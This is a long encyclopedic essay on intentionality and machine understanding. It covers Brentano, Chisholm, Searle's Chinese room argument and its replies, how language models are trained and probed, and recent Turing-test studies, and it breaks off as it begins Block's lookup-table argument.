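# Understanding and intentionality in artificial intelligence, in analytic philosophy of mind and its phenomenological and semiotic critics

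## What understanding and intentionality mean

Intentionality, in philosophy, means aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, introduce the idea by contrasting a belief, which can be about icebergs, with an iceberg, which isn't about anything. Philosophers who ask whether a machine can think often ask whether anything that happens in the machine, or that it produces, can be about something, and whether the machine understands it. Descartes had doubts of this kind in the seventeenth century. He granted that people might build a machine that utters words, but denied that it could ever give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, observe that language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, appear to give such answers. Philosophers still disagree about whether the models understand any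 of what is said.

### A belief, a forecast and a chatbot

Suppose Ann looks out of the window and comes to believe that it is raining. The newspaper on her table contains a forecast of rain. She asks a chatbot about the weather in her town, and the reply on her screen is "It is raining."

The belief, the forecast and the reply are all about the weather, and they represent it as being a certain way. Philosophers call what a state or sentence represents to be the case its content. A representation with content has a correctness condition, which is how the world must be for the representation to be right, so it can also be wrong. If the drops on the window come from a neighbour's hose and the sky is clear, Ann's belief is false, and so is the sentence on her screen. The puddle under the window may be good evidence of rain, but it has no correctness condition, so it is not wrong if the hose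 made it.

The content of an expression is more than its reference, which is the thing or things in the world it picks out. Every animal with a heart also has kidneys, so "has a heart" and "has kidneys" apply to exactly the same animals. But telling someone that Dolly the sheep has a heart does not tell them that she has kidneys. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, uses a pair of this sort, adapted from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, to show that two expressions can share a reference and differ in content. A name can also lack a reference, as "Zeus" does, but Speaks still counts "Zeus" as a case of intentionality because it purports to be about someone.

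Intentionality, in the technical sense, means being about something. Ann's belief that it is raining, her fear of catching cold and her intention to take an umbrella are all intentional states. An intention to act is one kind among many.

### Brentano's mark of the mental

The modern discussion goes back to the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano, who revived a medieval term in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* of 1874. Brentano wanted to give psychology its own subject matter, so he needed a criterion to separate mental phenomena from physical ones, and he chose directedness. Every judgment affirms or denies something, all love is love of something, and every desire is a desire for something. Brentano held that nothing physical is directed in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* distinguishes three theses in Brentano's account: that mental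 states are directed at things other than themselves, that the objects they are directed at have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", and that all mental states, and only mental states, have this feature.

Brentano's term "inexistence" has misled many readers. Tim Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, insists that in 1874 it meant that the object exists *in* the act of thinking or perceiving, not that the object does not exist. Brentano believed that science can study only appearances, so he was classifying what appears in consciousness, separating the hearing from the sound, rather than explaining how a mind can be directed at things outside it. His theory also had no propositions, the contents that that-clauses express. On his view, to judge that it is raining is to acknowledge the existence of rain.

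The object of a thought may not exist, and this became a puzzle that Brentano took up in 1911. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, but if Ann thinks of something, only Ann must exist. Brentano concluded that thinking may be only "quasi-relational", meaning that it resembles a relation. Dennett and Haugeland reject the solution of treating the idea in the thinker's head as the object of the thought. Someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one, so the idea cannot be what that person wants.

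### Chisholm's sentences

In *Perceiving* (1957), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm restated Brentano's thesis as a claim about language. He proposed three marks of an intentional sentence, any one of which is sufficient.

- **Existence.** The sentence uses a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything answers to it. "Ann believes that Zeus is angry" can be true though Zeus does not exist. "Ann is sitting in the bath" cannot be true without a bath.
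- **Truth.** The sentence contains a clause, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. Ann may believe that it is raining whether or not it is.
- **Substitution.** Swapping one name or description for another that picks out the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. In 1944, Chisholm notes, most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

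Logicians call sentences that resist such swaps intensional, with an *s*, which is a property of language and easy to confuse with intentionality.

Chisholm's version of the thesis is that we can describe everything non-psychological without sentences of this kind, but to describe believing, wanting or perceiving we need either such sentences or special terms that we need nowhere else. His example of a harmless exception is "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12". It has the marks of such a sentence, but we can replace it without loss by saying that if you press the keys for 7 and 5, the register will produce a slip marked 12.

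One might try to paraphrase away Ann's belief in a similar way, by defining believing through what people are disposed to say, and then defining what their words mean through their behaviour. Chisholm tests a definition of the second sort, which he takes from the logician Rudolf Carnap. Roughly, Karl's word *Hund* means whatever Karl is willing to call *Hund*. But if Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes to "*Hund*?", the fox meets the condition for being a *Hund*. The obvious repair is to say that the word covers whatever Karl *believes* to be a dog, but then the definition relies on belief, which it was supposed to help explain. Quine agreed that terms like "believe" and "mean" can be defined only through one another. Chisholm took this to support Brentano, while Quine took it as a reason to keep such terms out of serious science.

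The marks work less well as a test for intentionality. "Ann knows that it is raining" implies that it is raining, so it fails the truth test and passes only the substitution test. "The blue line on the map represents the river" describes a clear case of aboutness, but another name for the river can replace "the river" without affecting the sentence's truth. Statements of natural law resist substitution even though they are not about anything mental.

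Chisholm's more lasting effect was to change the question. Crane complains that Brentano's claim was about phenomena and had nothing to do with verbs, and that Quine and later Donald Davidson mistook Chisholm's version for the original. Brentano had asked about acts of consciousness. After Chisholm, analytic philosophers mostly asked about states such as belief and desire, and about the contents that a that-clause specifies. One can ask whether a computer has such states without first asking whether it experiences anything.

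### Original and derived intentionality

The printed forecast is a problem for Brentano's claim that only mental phenomena have intentionality, because it is ink on paper and yet it is about the weather. The usual answer is that the ink has only derived intentionality. Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing has only because people use or interpret it in a certain way, as with a road sign. Original intentionality, which some authors call intrinsic, is aboutness that a thing has in its own right. Chisholm already reasoned this way about words when he said that *Einhorn* designates unicorns because German speakers use it to designate them. John Searle is the best-known defender of the distinction. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grounds the derived intentionality of language in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain.

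Speaks describes one attempt, begun by Paul Grice, to explain the borrowing. On this account, what a speaker means by a sentence depends on the belief she intends to produce in her hearers by getting them to recognise that intention. The sentence's meaning in a community then depends on what members of the community mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics reply that people also use language in silent thought, and sometimes talk without any such intention.

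Ann's belief is the standard case of original intentionality, and the forecast is a standard case of derived intentionality. Which kind does the chatbot's sentence have? Dennett and Haugeland discuss an earlier version of this case, in which a computer holds the contents of an encyclopedia and answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were talking to somebody. Most people would say that the system is still a tool, and that its answers are about whatever they are about because of us. Dennett and Haugeland call this reasoning persuasive but say it is not really an argument. They think it more promising to deny that even human mental states have a special, underived aboutness.

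Original intentionality may still have an explanation, and many philosophers who accept the distinction hope to find one in causes, biological function or something else that the natural sciences can recognise.

### Functionalism and the computational theory of mind

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. The belief that it is raining is the state that is typically caused by seeing or hearing rain, leads to other beliefs (such as that the washing is getting wet), and, together with a wish to stay dry, makes a person reach for an umbrella. If a machine's state played that whole role, a functionalist would call it the same belief.

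The computational theory of mind adds that mental processes are computations. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explains this through games. A formal system has tokens, a starting position, and rules that fix which moves are legal. In peg solitaire, for example, thirty-two pegs fill all but the central hole of a board, and the player removes pegs by jumping others over them. A second game uses thirty-three dominoes, one for each hole, and two baskets, one for "full" and one for "empty". With suitable rules for moving dominoes between baskets, every position and move in one game has a counterpart in the other. Haugeland calls such games formally equivalent. A computer is a formal system that makes its own moves. If thinking consists in such moves, neurons and silicon could carry out the same thinking, just as the same game can be played with pegs or dominoes.

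A program's rules apply to tokens without reference to what the tokens mean. *Philosophy of AI* (2025) gives the example of a row of switches in the state 1010110, which under present conventions could stand for the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey. Searle starts from this point when he argues that running a program is not enough for understanding. A functionalist need not accept the computational theory, because a mental state's causal role may include interactions with the world that no program specifies.

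### Three senses of "understand"

Millière and Buckner warn that researchers use words like "understanding" in different ways and so risk talking past one another. Three uses matter most in discussions of machines.

To understand a language is to know what its words and sentences mean. Ann understands "The pressure is falling" if she knows English, even if she does not know why falling pressure tends to bring rain. To understand a subject matter is to grasp how its parts are related, well enough to explain things and cope with new cases. A meteorologist can understand rain without being able to follow a weather bulletin in Portuguese. To understand a person or a situation is to see what matters in it and to whom. When Ann proposes a walk and her brother answers "It's raining", she understands him only if she gathers that he would rather stay in. Showing that a machine has or lacks understanding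 in one of these senses does not settle whether it has it in the others. Searle's thought experiment, for example, concerns understanding a language, Chinese, while a physics exam tests understanding of a subject matter.

### Consciousness, phenomenology and semiotics

A state is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's famous phrase, there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone feels cold rain on the neck. The belief that 5 is a prime number has content, but philosophers dispute whether there is anything it is like to have it. Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action.

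Analytic philosophers sometimes call the felt character of a state its "phenomenology". Here the word means the tradition that Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano's, founded around 1900. Phenomenologists describe experience as people live it, including the place of the body and of other people in it, and ask how things come to have meaning for someone. Moran (2013) writes in *Intentionality* that they tend to reject the picture of a mind that represents an outer world from within, and to start from a shared world that already makes sense to those who live in it.

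Semioticians study signs, from words and road signs to smoke and symptoms of disease, and ask what makes one thing stand for another. Many follow Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign needs an interpretant, an effect through which someone or something takes the sign to stand for its object.

### How a language model works

A language model starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which at first is the same wherever that token occurs. The network then revises the vectors layer by layer. In the transformer, the design that nearly all current models use, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", one of Millière and Buckner's examples, the vector for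 "it" can thereby take up information from "class". From the final vectors the model computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The model gets a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm measures the prediction's error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. To generate text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and runs again on the result.

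The result at this stage is a base model, which continues text plausibly but converses poorly. Given "Is it raining?", it may add three more questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample prompts paired with good responses. They then have people rank alternative responses, and use the rankings to adjust the model toward answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Ann's chatbot has gone through both stages.

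Nobody writes the resulting network's rules by hand, so researchers have to find out what goes on inside it. One tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to identify a feature of the input from the network's internal activity. For example, the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is", because its subject is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers record the network's activity on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe also succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activity carries information about grammatical number.

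The model might still not use that information. To find out, researchers perform an intervention, deliberately changing the model's internal activity and observing the effects. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which a model became worse at matching verbs to subjects after researchers erased information about grammatical number from its activity.

Researchers can also combine the two methods to study a mistake. Suppose the model puts a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe classifies its activity as "plural". If researchers shift that activity toward "singular" without changing anything else, and the correct verb appears, they have some evidence that the model's internal state represented the subject's number incorrectly. Millière and Buckner add that a state can be incorrect only if its function is to represent one thing and not another. Explaining what gives it that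 function requires a theory of content, which neither the probe nor the intervention supplies.

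## Whether running a program can be enough for understanding

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will answer that he did not, though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they stored a "script", a representation of what people know about restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories.

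In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) rejected both claims of what he called strong AI: that a computer with the right program really is a mind, which literally understands things, and that the program thereby explains human cognition. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they let researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely.

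### The Chinese room

Searle tests a theory of the mind by imagining that his own mind works as the theory requires. He imagines being locked in a room and given a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the symbols are just squiggles to him. He then gets a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first by the shapes of the symbols alone. Finally he gets a third batch, with more English rules for handing back certain symbols in response to certain others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

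The same people also give Searle stories in English and ask him about them in English, and he answers as any English speaker would. Suppose the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that readers outside the room can't tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He knows what the English words mean but still has no idea what the Chinese ones mean. He has everything that Schank's computer has and understands nothing of the Chinese stories, so he concludes that the computer understands nothing of them either. He grants that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French better than German, but he holds that he and the computer don't understand Chinese to any degree.

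Searle is more cautious about whether the program explains human understanding. Someone might hold that when Searle understands English, he is only manipulating more symbols by more rules. He admits he has not shown this to be false, but says nobody has given any reason to believe it.

The article's abstract presents the whole discussion as the consequences of two propositions. The first, which Searle takes to be an empirical fact, is that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. The second is that running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality. It follows that the brain cannot produce intentionality just by running a program. Searle uses the Chinese room to support the second proposition.

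### The argument in four lines

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) restated the argument as a short derivation he had first published in a 1984 book. "Syntax" here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" means what the symbols are about.

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
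4. So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

People specify programs with rules that mention neither meanings nor any particular hardware, so it is hard to dispute that programs, as specified, are formal. It is much less clear whether a machine running a program also has only formal properties.

Few philosophers deny that minds have contents. Searle mentions some who think that semantics is an illusion and that the brain, like a computer, has only syntax. Others, notably Daniel Dennett, accept that people have beliefs about things but deny that this aboutness is original in Searle's sense.

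Most of the dispute concerns the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Searle defends it in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He says it is, at one level, true by definition, because he uses "formal elements" to mean elements with no intrinsic meaning, but he also says the Chinese room demonstrated it. If the claim is true by definition, a critic can accept it and still ask whether a working computer contains only formal elements in that sense. If it is substantive, it depends on the Chinese room and on the inference from "the man understands no Chinese" to "nothing here understands Chinese".

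Some critics object that the symbols in the room are Chinese, and so have meaning whether or not the man knows it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replies that the symbols have only derived intentionality, which comes from the Chinese speakers outside, and that nobody acquires original intentionality by shuffling them.

### The man and the system

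According to the systems reply, the understanding belongs to the whole system in the room, and Searle is only one part of it. He does the work of a computer's central processor, while the rest of the system consists of the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Defenders of the reply accept Searle's report that he understands no Chinese, but deny that anything follows from it about the system. They therefore deny that the thought experiment establishes his premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

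Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Nothing in the system would then be outside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. The system would be just a part of him, Searle says, so it could not understand Chinese either.

The fact that the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese does not show that no part of him understands it, because a part of a person may do things that the person cannot. In an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, parts of a cricketer's brain may solve the difficult equations involved in catching a ball, although the cricketer could not solve them on paper.

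Searle sees no reason to think that the system understands Chinese. He contrasts the two supposed subsystems in the man's head. The one for English knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, whereas the one for Chinese knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He argues that the only ground for crediting the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it has the right inputs, outputs and program, and whether those are enough is the point in dispute. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have shown that the system understands. But Searle also assumes the point in dispute, because he credits the Chinese subsystem only with what the man knows about the symbols, and those who think the subsystem understands never claimed that the man knew more.

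Searle also argues that the systems reply would make his stomach a mind, since one can describe digestion as information processing. A defender can answer that digestion does not run a program for answering questions in Chinese. Searle replies that nothing prevents an observer from interpreting it that way, and he later developed this idea into a separate argument.

The virtual-mind reply holds that a running program may create a new agent, distinct from both the operator and the machine, much as one games console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits early versions to Marvin Minsky and to Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. David Cole imagines the people outside asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers are not Searle's,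 because his height and his breakfast play no part in producing them. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories, and deny knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant.

On this account, memorising the rules changes nothing, since it would put two minds in one head. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such understanding could exist without affecting the operator's own consciousness. Cole's conclusion is also conditional. A novelist can write letters from two characters with different memories, though neither character exists. The systems and virtual-mind replies block Searle's inference from the man to everything else in the room, but they do not refute his conclusion, because they give no independent reason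 to believe that the program creates understanding.

### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?*, published alongside Searle's article, Churchland and Churchland (1990) agree with him that the room does not understand Chinese, but they object that he has no right to assume that syntax is insufficient for semantics. Researchers in classical AI, who wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols, were betting that the right arrangement of syntax would produce the same cognitive states as a human brain. Churchland and Churchland say that denying this at the outset begs the question against those researchers.

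They illustrate the fault with a parallel argument. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. It concludes that electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it. Someone could have offered this argument soon after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To prove the premise about forces, he could have pumped a magnet up and down in a dark room, which would have stayed dark.

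The conclusion is false, since light is an electromagnetic wave. The man's magnet does produce waves, but it oscillates too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and the waves are far too long and weak for the eye to detect. The dark room is a bad guide to the nature of light, and Churchland and Churchland think Searle's room is an equally bad guide to the nature of meaning, which people understand even less well than Maxwell's contemporaries understood light.

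Searle replies that the cases are not alike. Physicists can explain how electromagnetic radiation causes everything that light does, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers beyond producing the next step of the program. He adds that the premise about syntax is a logical truth, and tries to show this by supposing that it is false and that shuffling the symbols somehow amounts to thinking in Chinese. The man then gets bored and treats the symbols as chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the shuffling makes one of these interpretations correct and the others wrong.

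The chess example is convincing for symbols considered on their own, but less convincing for a system whose states have causal connections to one another and to the world, because how someone interprets a thing may differ from its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a photograph of the computing pioneer Alan Turing is still a photograph of Turing even if someone takes it for a picture of another man. To extend the example to a whole working system, Searle would need to show that no such connections could determine what its states are about.

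The luminous room removes some of the argument's support without refuting its conclusion. Churchland and Churchland also expected classical AI to fail, but their reason was that its programs were slow at things brains do quickly, such as recognising objects.

### Running a program

The premise that programs are formal also needs scrutiny. David Chalmers wrote a parody of the four-line argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about what happens when someone follows a recipe from the way it is written. Likewise, when a computer runs a program, physical states cause other physical states, and these may have properties that do not appear in the written program.

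If Chalmers is right, the four-line argument uses "program" in two senses. The text of a program is purely formal, but strong AI is a claim about machines that run one. Searle's answer is that real computers do have causal powers (his own give off heat and hum), but these depend on the hardware, which strong AI says is irrelevant. The parody also helps him, because a baker who follows the recipe with sawdust instead of flour will not get a cake, whereas strong AI implies that any material will do, including beer cans and windmills.

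Chalmers can reply that Searle considers the program's text and the particular hardware but overlooks the pattern of cause and effect that every machine running the program must share. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains Chalmers's test for when a simulation is the real thing. If a property depends only on how a system's parts are organised, then anything with the same organisation has the property. Playing solitaire depends only on organisation, since a player can use dominoes in place of pegs. Wetness does not, and Searle often points out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Functionalists think understanding is like solitaire, Searle thinks it is like wetness, and the four-line argument does not show which view is right.

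### The wall and the word processor

By 1992 Searle thought he had conceded too much in saying that computers have a syntax. He now held that whether something computes depends on an observer. Physics has no 0s and 1s, and people assign them to a computer's voltages. They could assign them to other things too. He suggested that the countless movements of the molecules in a wall include some pattern with the same structure as WordStar, an early word-processing program. But whether Ann has a mind does not depend on how anyone describes her. If computation does depend on how people describe things, the theory that her mind is a computation lacks a clear sense.

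If a wall could count as running WordStar, that would do more damage to the computational theory than the Chinese room does, but the theory's defenders have a good answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block, Chalmers and John Haugeland all point out that a system running a program must do more than pass through a matching series of states. It must also be true that the system would have gone into other states if the input had been different. A computer running WordStar will display K if someone types K instead of J, but nothing anyone could do to the wall counts as typing a different letter. Haugeland adds that a system must be able to reliably write its symbols and read them back, which rules out patterns that someone merely picks out afterwards.

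Georges Rey objects to an earlier step in the reasoning. He argues that a property is not relative to observers just because physicists do not define it, since they do not define kidneys either. These answers resolve the problem of the wall but leave a smaller one. A machine that meets all the conditions might meet them under several descriptions at once, so its causal organisation may still not determine whether it is working on chess or on Chinese.

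### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics accept that Schank's program understands nothing and propose a different machine. In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal links to real hamburgers. Searle responds that anyone who argues this way has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines his room inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

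According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor thought this showed only that a little man is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world. Other links might work. Defenders of the robot reply agree with Searle that programs alone do not suffice, so they do not dispute any of the four lines of his argument. They dispute his further claim that connecting the program to the world would add nothing to its understanding. The problem of symbol grounding is the question of what those connections would have to be like.

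The brain-simulator reply challenges the premise about syntax more directly. Suppose the program reproduces, neuron by neuron, the firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. If the machine does not understand the story, it seems hard to say why the speaker does. Searle first remarks that the reply is odd coming from people who held that one can understand the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the symbols in the room with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man turns valves on and off according to his English instructions, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the arrangement copies only the formal structure of the firings, not the causal properties by which a brain produces intentional states.

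In the original room, Searle could appeal to his own ignorance of Chinese, but his argument about the pipes rests on the intuition that waterworks do not understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this intuition with a thought experiment by the philosopher G. W. Leibniz, who imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. A visitor to an enlarged brain would also see no thoughts, so the same intuition may wrongly imply that brains do not understand either.

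A variant of the case removes the man. Surgeons replace a speaker's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that, on Searle's view, the patient would go on talking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. In *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, Whitmer defends Searle by denying that his view implies this. The chips interact with the neurons and with one another, so the actual causal relations survive in a new material, and the patient's intentional states may survive with them. According to Whitmer, Searle would reject only the further claim that a program representing the chips' activity in 0s and 1s is enough for such states. This reading seems reasonable, but a computer running such a program also contains real causes and effects, and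 Searle needs to explain why those are of the wrong kind. His conclusion would be false if the brain's organisation were enough for understanding, which the brain-simulator reply makes seem possible but does not prove.

The other-minds reply appeals to how we know that other people understand. Ann knows that her brother understands English because of how he behaves, so if a machine behaves as well as he does, consistency seems to require her to credit it with understanding too. Searle answers that the issue is what she attributes to her brother, not how she knows he has it, and that the right computations and outputs can occur without it. The Chinese room argument was supposed to establish that last claim, so his answer cannot persuade someone who doubts the argument. But even excellent evidence can mislead, so the other-minds reply does not prove that the right program guarantees understanding.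 In 1950, Turing had already raised the question of how far behaviour can serve as a test.

### What Searle leaves open

Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that nothing could think solely because it runs the right program. People often cite it as a proof that machines cannot think, but Searle holds that humans are machines that think, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. He allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. He compares this to the question whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll, which only investigation can settle. A decade later he added that nobody had ruled out silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He even grants that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that the brain thinks and can be described as a digital computer.

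Searle holds that any system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. He says this follows trivially from the claim that brains cause minds. On one reading it does, because whatever produces a mind must have the power to produce one, but this does not show which features of the brain matter. Churchland and Churchland remark that an artificial mind need not smell bad when it rots, just as an artificial flying device need not lay eggs. They also describe chips, built by Carver Mead and his colleagues, that respond to real light and sound much as a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea do, without any of the biochemistry. Searle expects intentionality to depend on biochemistry as lactation does, but he offers this as an analogy without arguing for it in detail.

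The Chinese room alone therefore cannot show that a particular computer understands nothing. That conclusion also requires the premise that the computer has nothing relevant to understanding except its program. Searle assumed this about Schank's machine when he wrote that it had nothing more than he had in the room. He thought it scientifically out of the question that ordinary hardware might give off consciousness as it gives off heat, but he said the Chinese room was not meant to refute that idea.

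### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank's team wrote its scripts by hand, whereas training sets a language model's weights without any programmer writing a rule about hamburgers. The man in the room could in principle run such a model by doing all its arithmetic by hand. If the model has 100 billion weights and uses them all at each step, he must do roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation a second, each token would take him more than six thousand years.

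Dennett argued that such a slow system would not be intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Searle's claim is about understanding, and that meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

Churchland and Churchland had a more principled reason for exempting neural networks. A network transforms lists of numbers, and manipulating symbols by rules is only one skill it may or may not learn. They took Searle's argument to be about such manipulation, so it would not apply to networks. Searle replied that a serial machine can compute anything a parallel network can, and that people usually ran networks on ordinary computers. He also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit in the network, and none of whom knows any Chinese. Churchland and Churchland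 replied that no neuron in their heads understands English either, and that a fair simulation of a brain would need 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than ten thousand Earths.

Searle is right that learned weights do not escape the premise that programs are formal. The man in the Chinese room can follow a table of numbers without understanding it, just as he can follow a script. Better answers do not undermine the argument either, because Searle had already granted in 1980 that the program's answers were as good as a native speaker's. This counts against Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, which holds that language models fatally undermine the Chinese room. Better answers do refute a different complaint, Robert Damper's from 2001, that a program able to converse like this was science fiction and that nobody could learn anything from imagining one.

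Learning does make a difference to the replies. Searle said that any intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of their programmers and users. Schank's team did know what each part of a script was supposed to stand for, but nobody gave a meaning to the individual weights of a language model. The man's ignorance also becomes a poorer guide to what the system is doing. While running the model by hand, he may at some point be adding numbers that carry the information that a sentence's subject is plural. He would not know this, but a probe could detect it and an intervention could show that the calculation depends on it. Carrying information about grammar is far from understanding a story, but the case supports the complaint that Searle drew conclusions about the system from what its operator knows.

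The weights also have a history, since they got their values from text that people wrote, often about rain and hamburgers. If somebody had rolled dice and happened to get the same numbers, the man would follow both books in the same way, because a formal description leaves out where the rules came from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories of content, such as Fred Dretske's, make a state's content depend on a history of selection or learning. If such a theory is correct, the trained model might have states that are about rain while the model produced by dice has none. That would be consistent with Searle's conclusion, because both models run the same program, but the trained one might understand Ann's question about the weather while the other does not.

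## What behaviour and inner mechanism show about understanding

We find out what people understand mostly by seeing what they can do. A teacher, for example, tests whether a pupil understands fractions by setting problems the pupil has not seen before. It is natural to try the same with machines. One could also claim that understanding simply is an ability, so that any machine that can do what an understanding person does understands too. Searle's Chinese room, in which a man gives perfect answers in Chinese without understanding them, is meant to be a counterexample to this claim. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't settle how reliably performance indicates understanding in practice, or what other evidence to look for.

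### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. In the game's first form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, so their looks and voices play no part. The interrogator tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what people now call the Turing test, the players are a human and a machine, and the interrogator tries to identify the human.

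Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People often quote these figures as his pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the prediction is separate from the test.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a controlled version with two separate groups, students at their university and people they recruited online. They registered the design in advance. Each interrogator spent five minutes chatting simultaneously with another participant and with one of four systems, and then said which of the two was human. The systems were GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played both with and without a "persona" prompt, which told them to adopt a particular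 human character and style. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives these results:

| System | Share of its games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that interrogators chose three suitably prompted systems as the human at least 50% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. GPT-4.5, when given a persona, was chosen significantly more often than the real people it played against, and LLaMa was statistically level with them. The study also included a replication with fifteen-minute conversations. The result is not limited to English. *Cultural Competence in Context*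 (2026) describes 36 games in Finnish, in which the researchers had expected the language and culture to give the model away. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with 3 undecided.

So machines can pass the test in short conversations, but the table also gives reasons to doubt that passing it measures understanding. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the trained network, its command of English or its knowledge. GPT-4o, which can discuss almost any subject, did no better than ELIZA, which works largely by spotting keywords. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, because the models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes that people make.

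### Block's lookup-table machine

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that passing the test would not be enough. He starts by removing the test's obvious flaws. Human judges can be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. They can also be too generous, as when Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to ELIZA, a program he had written.

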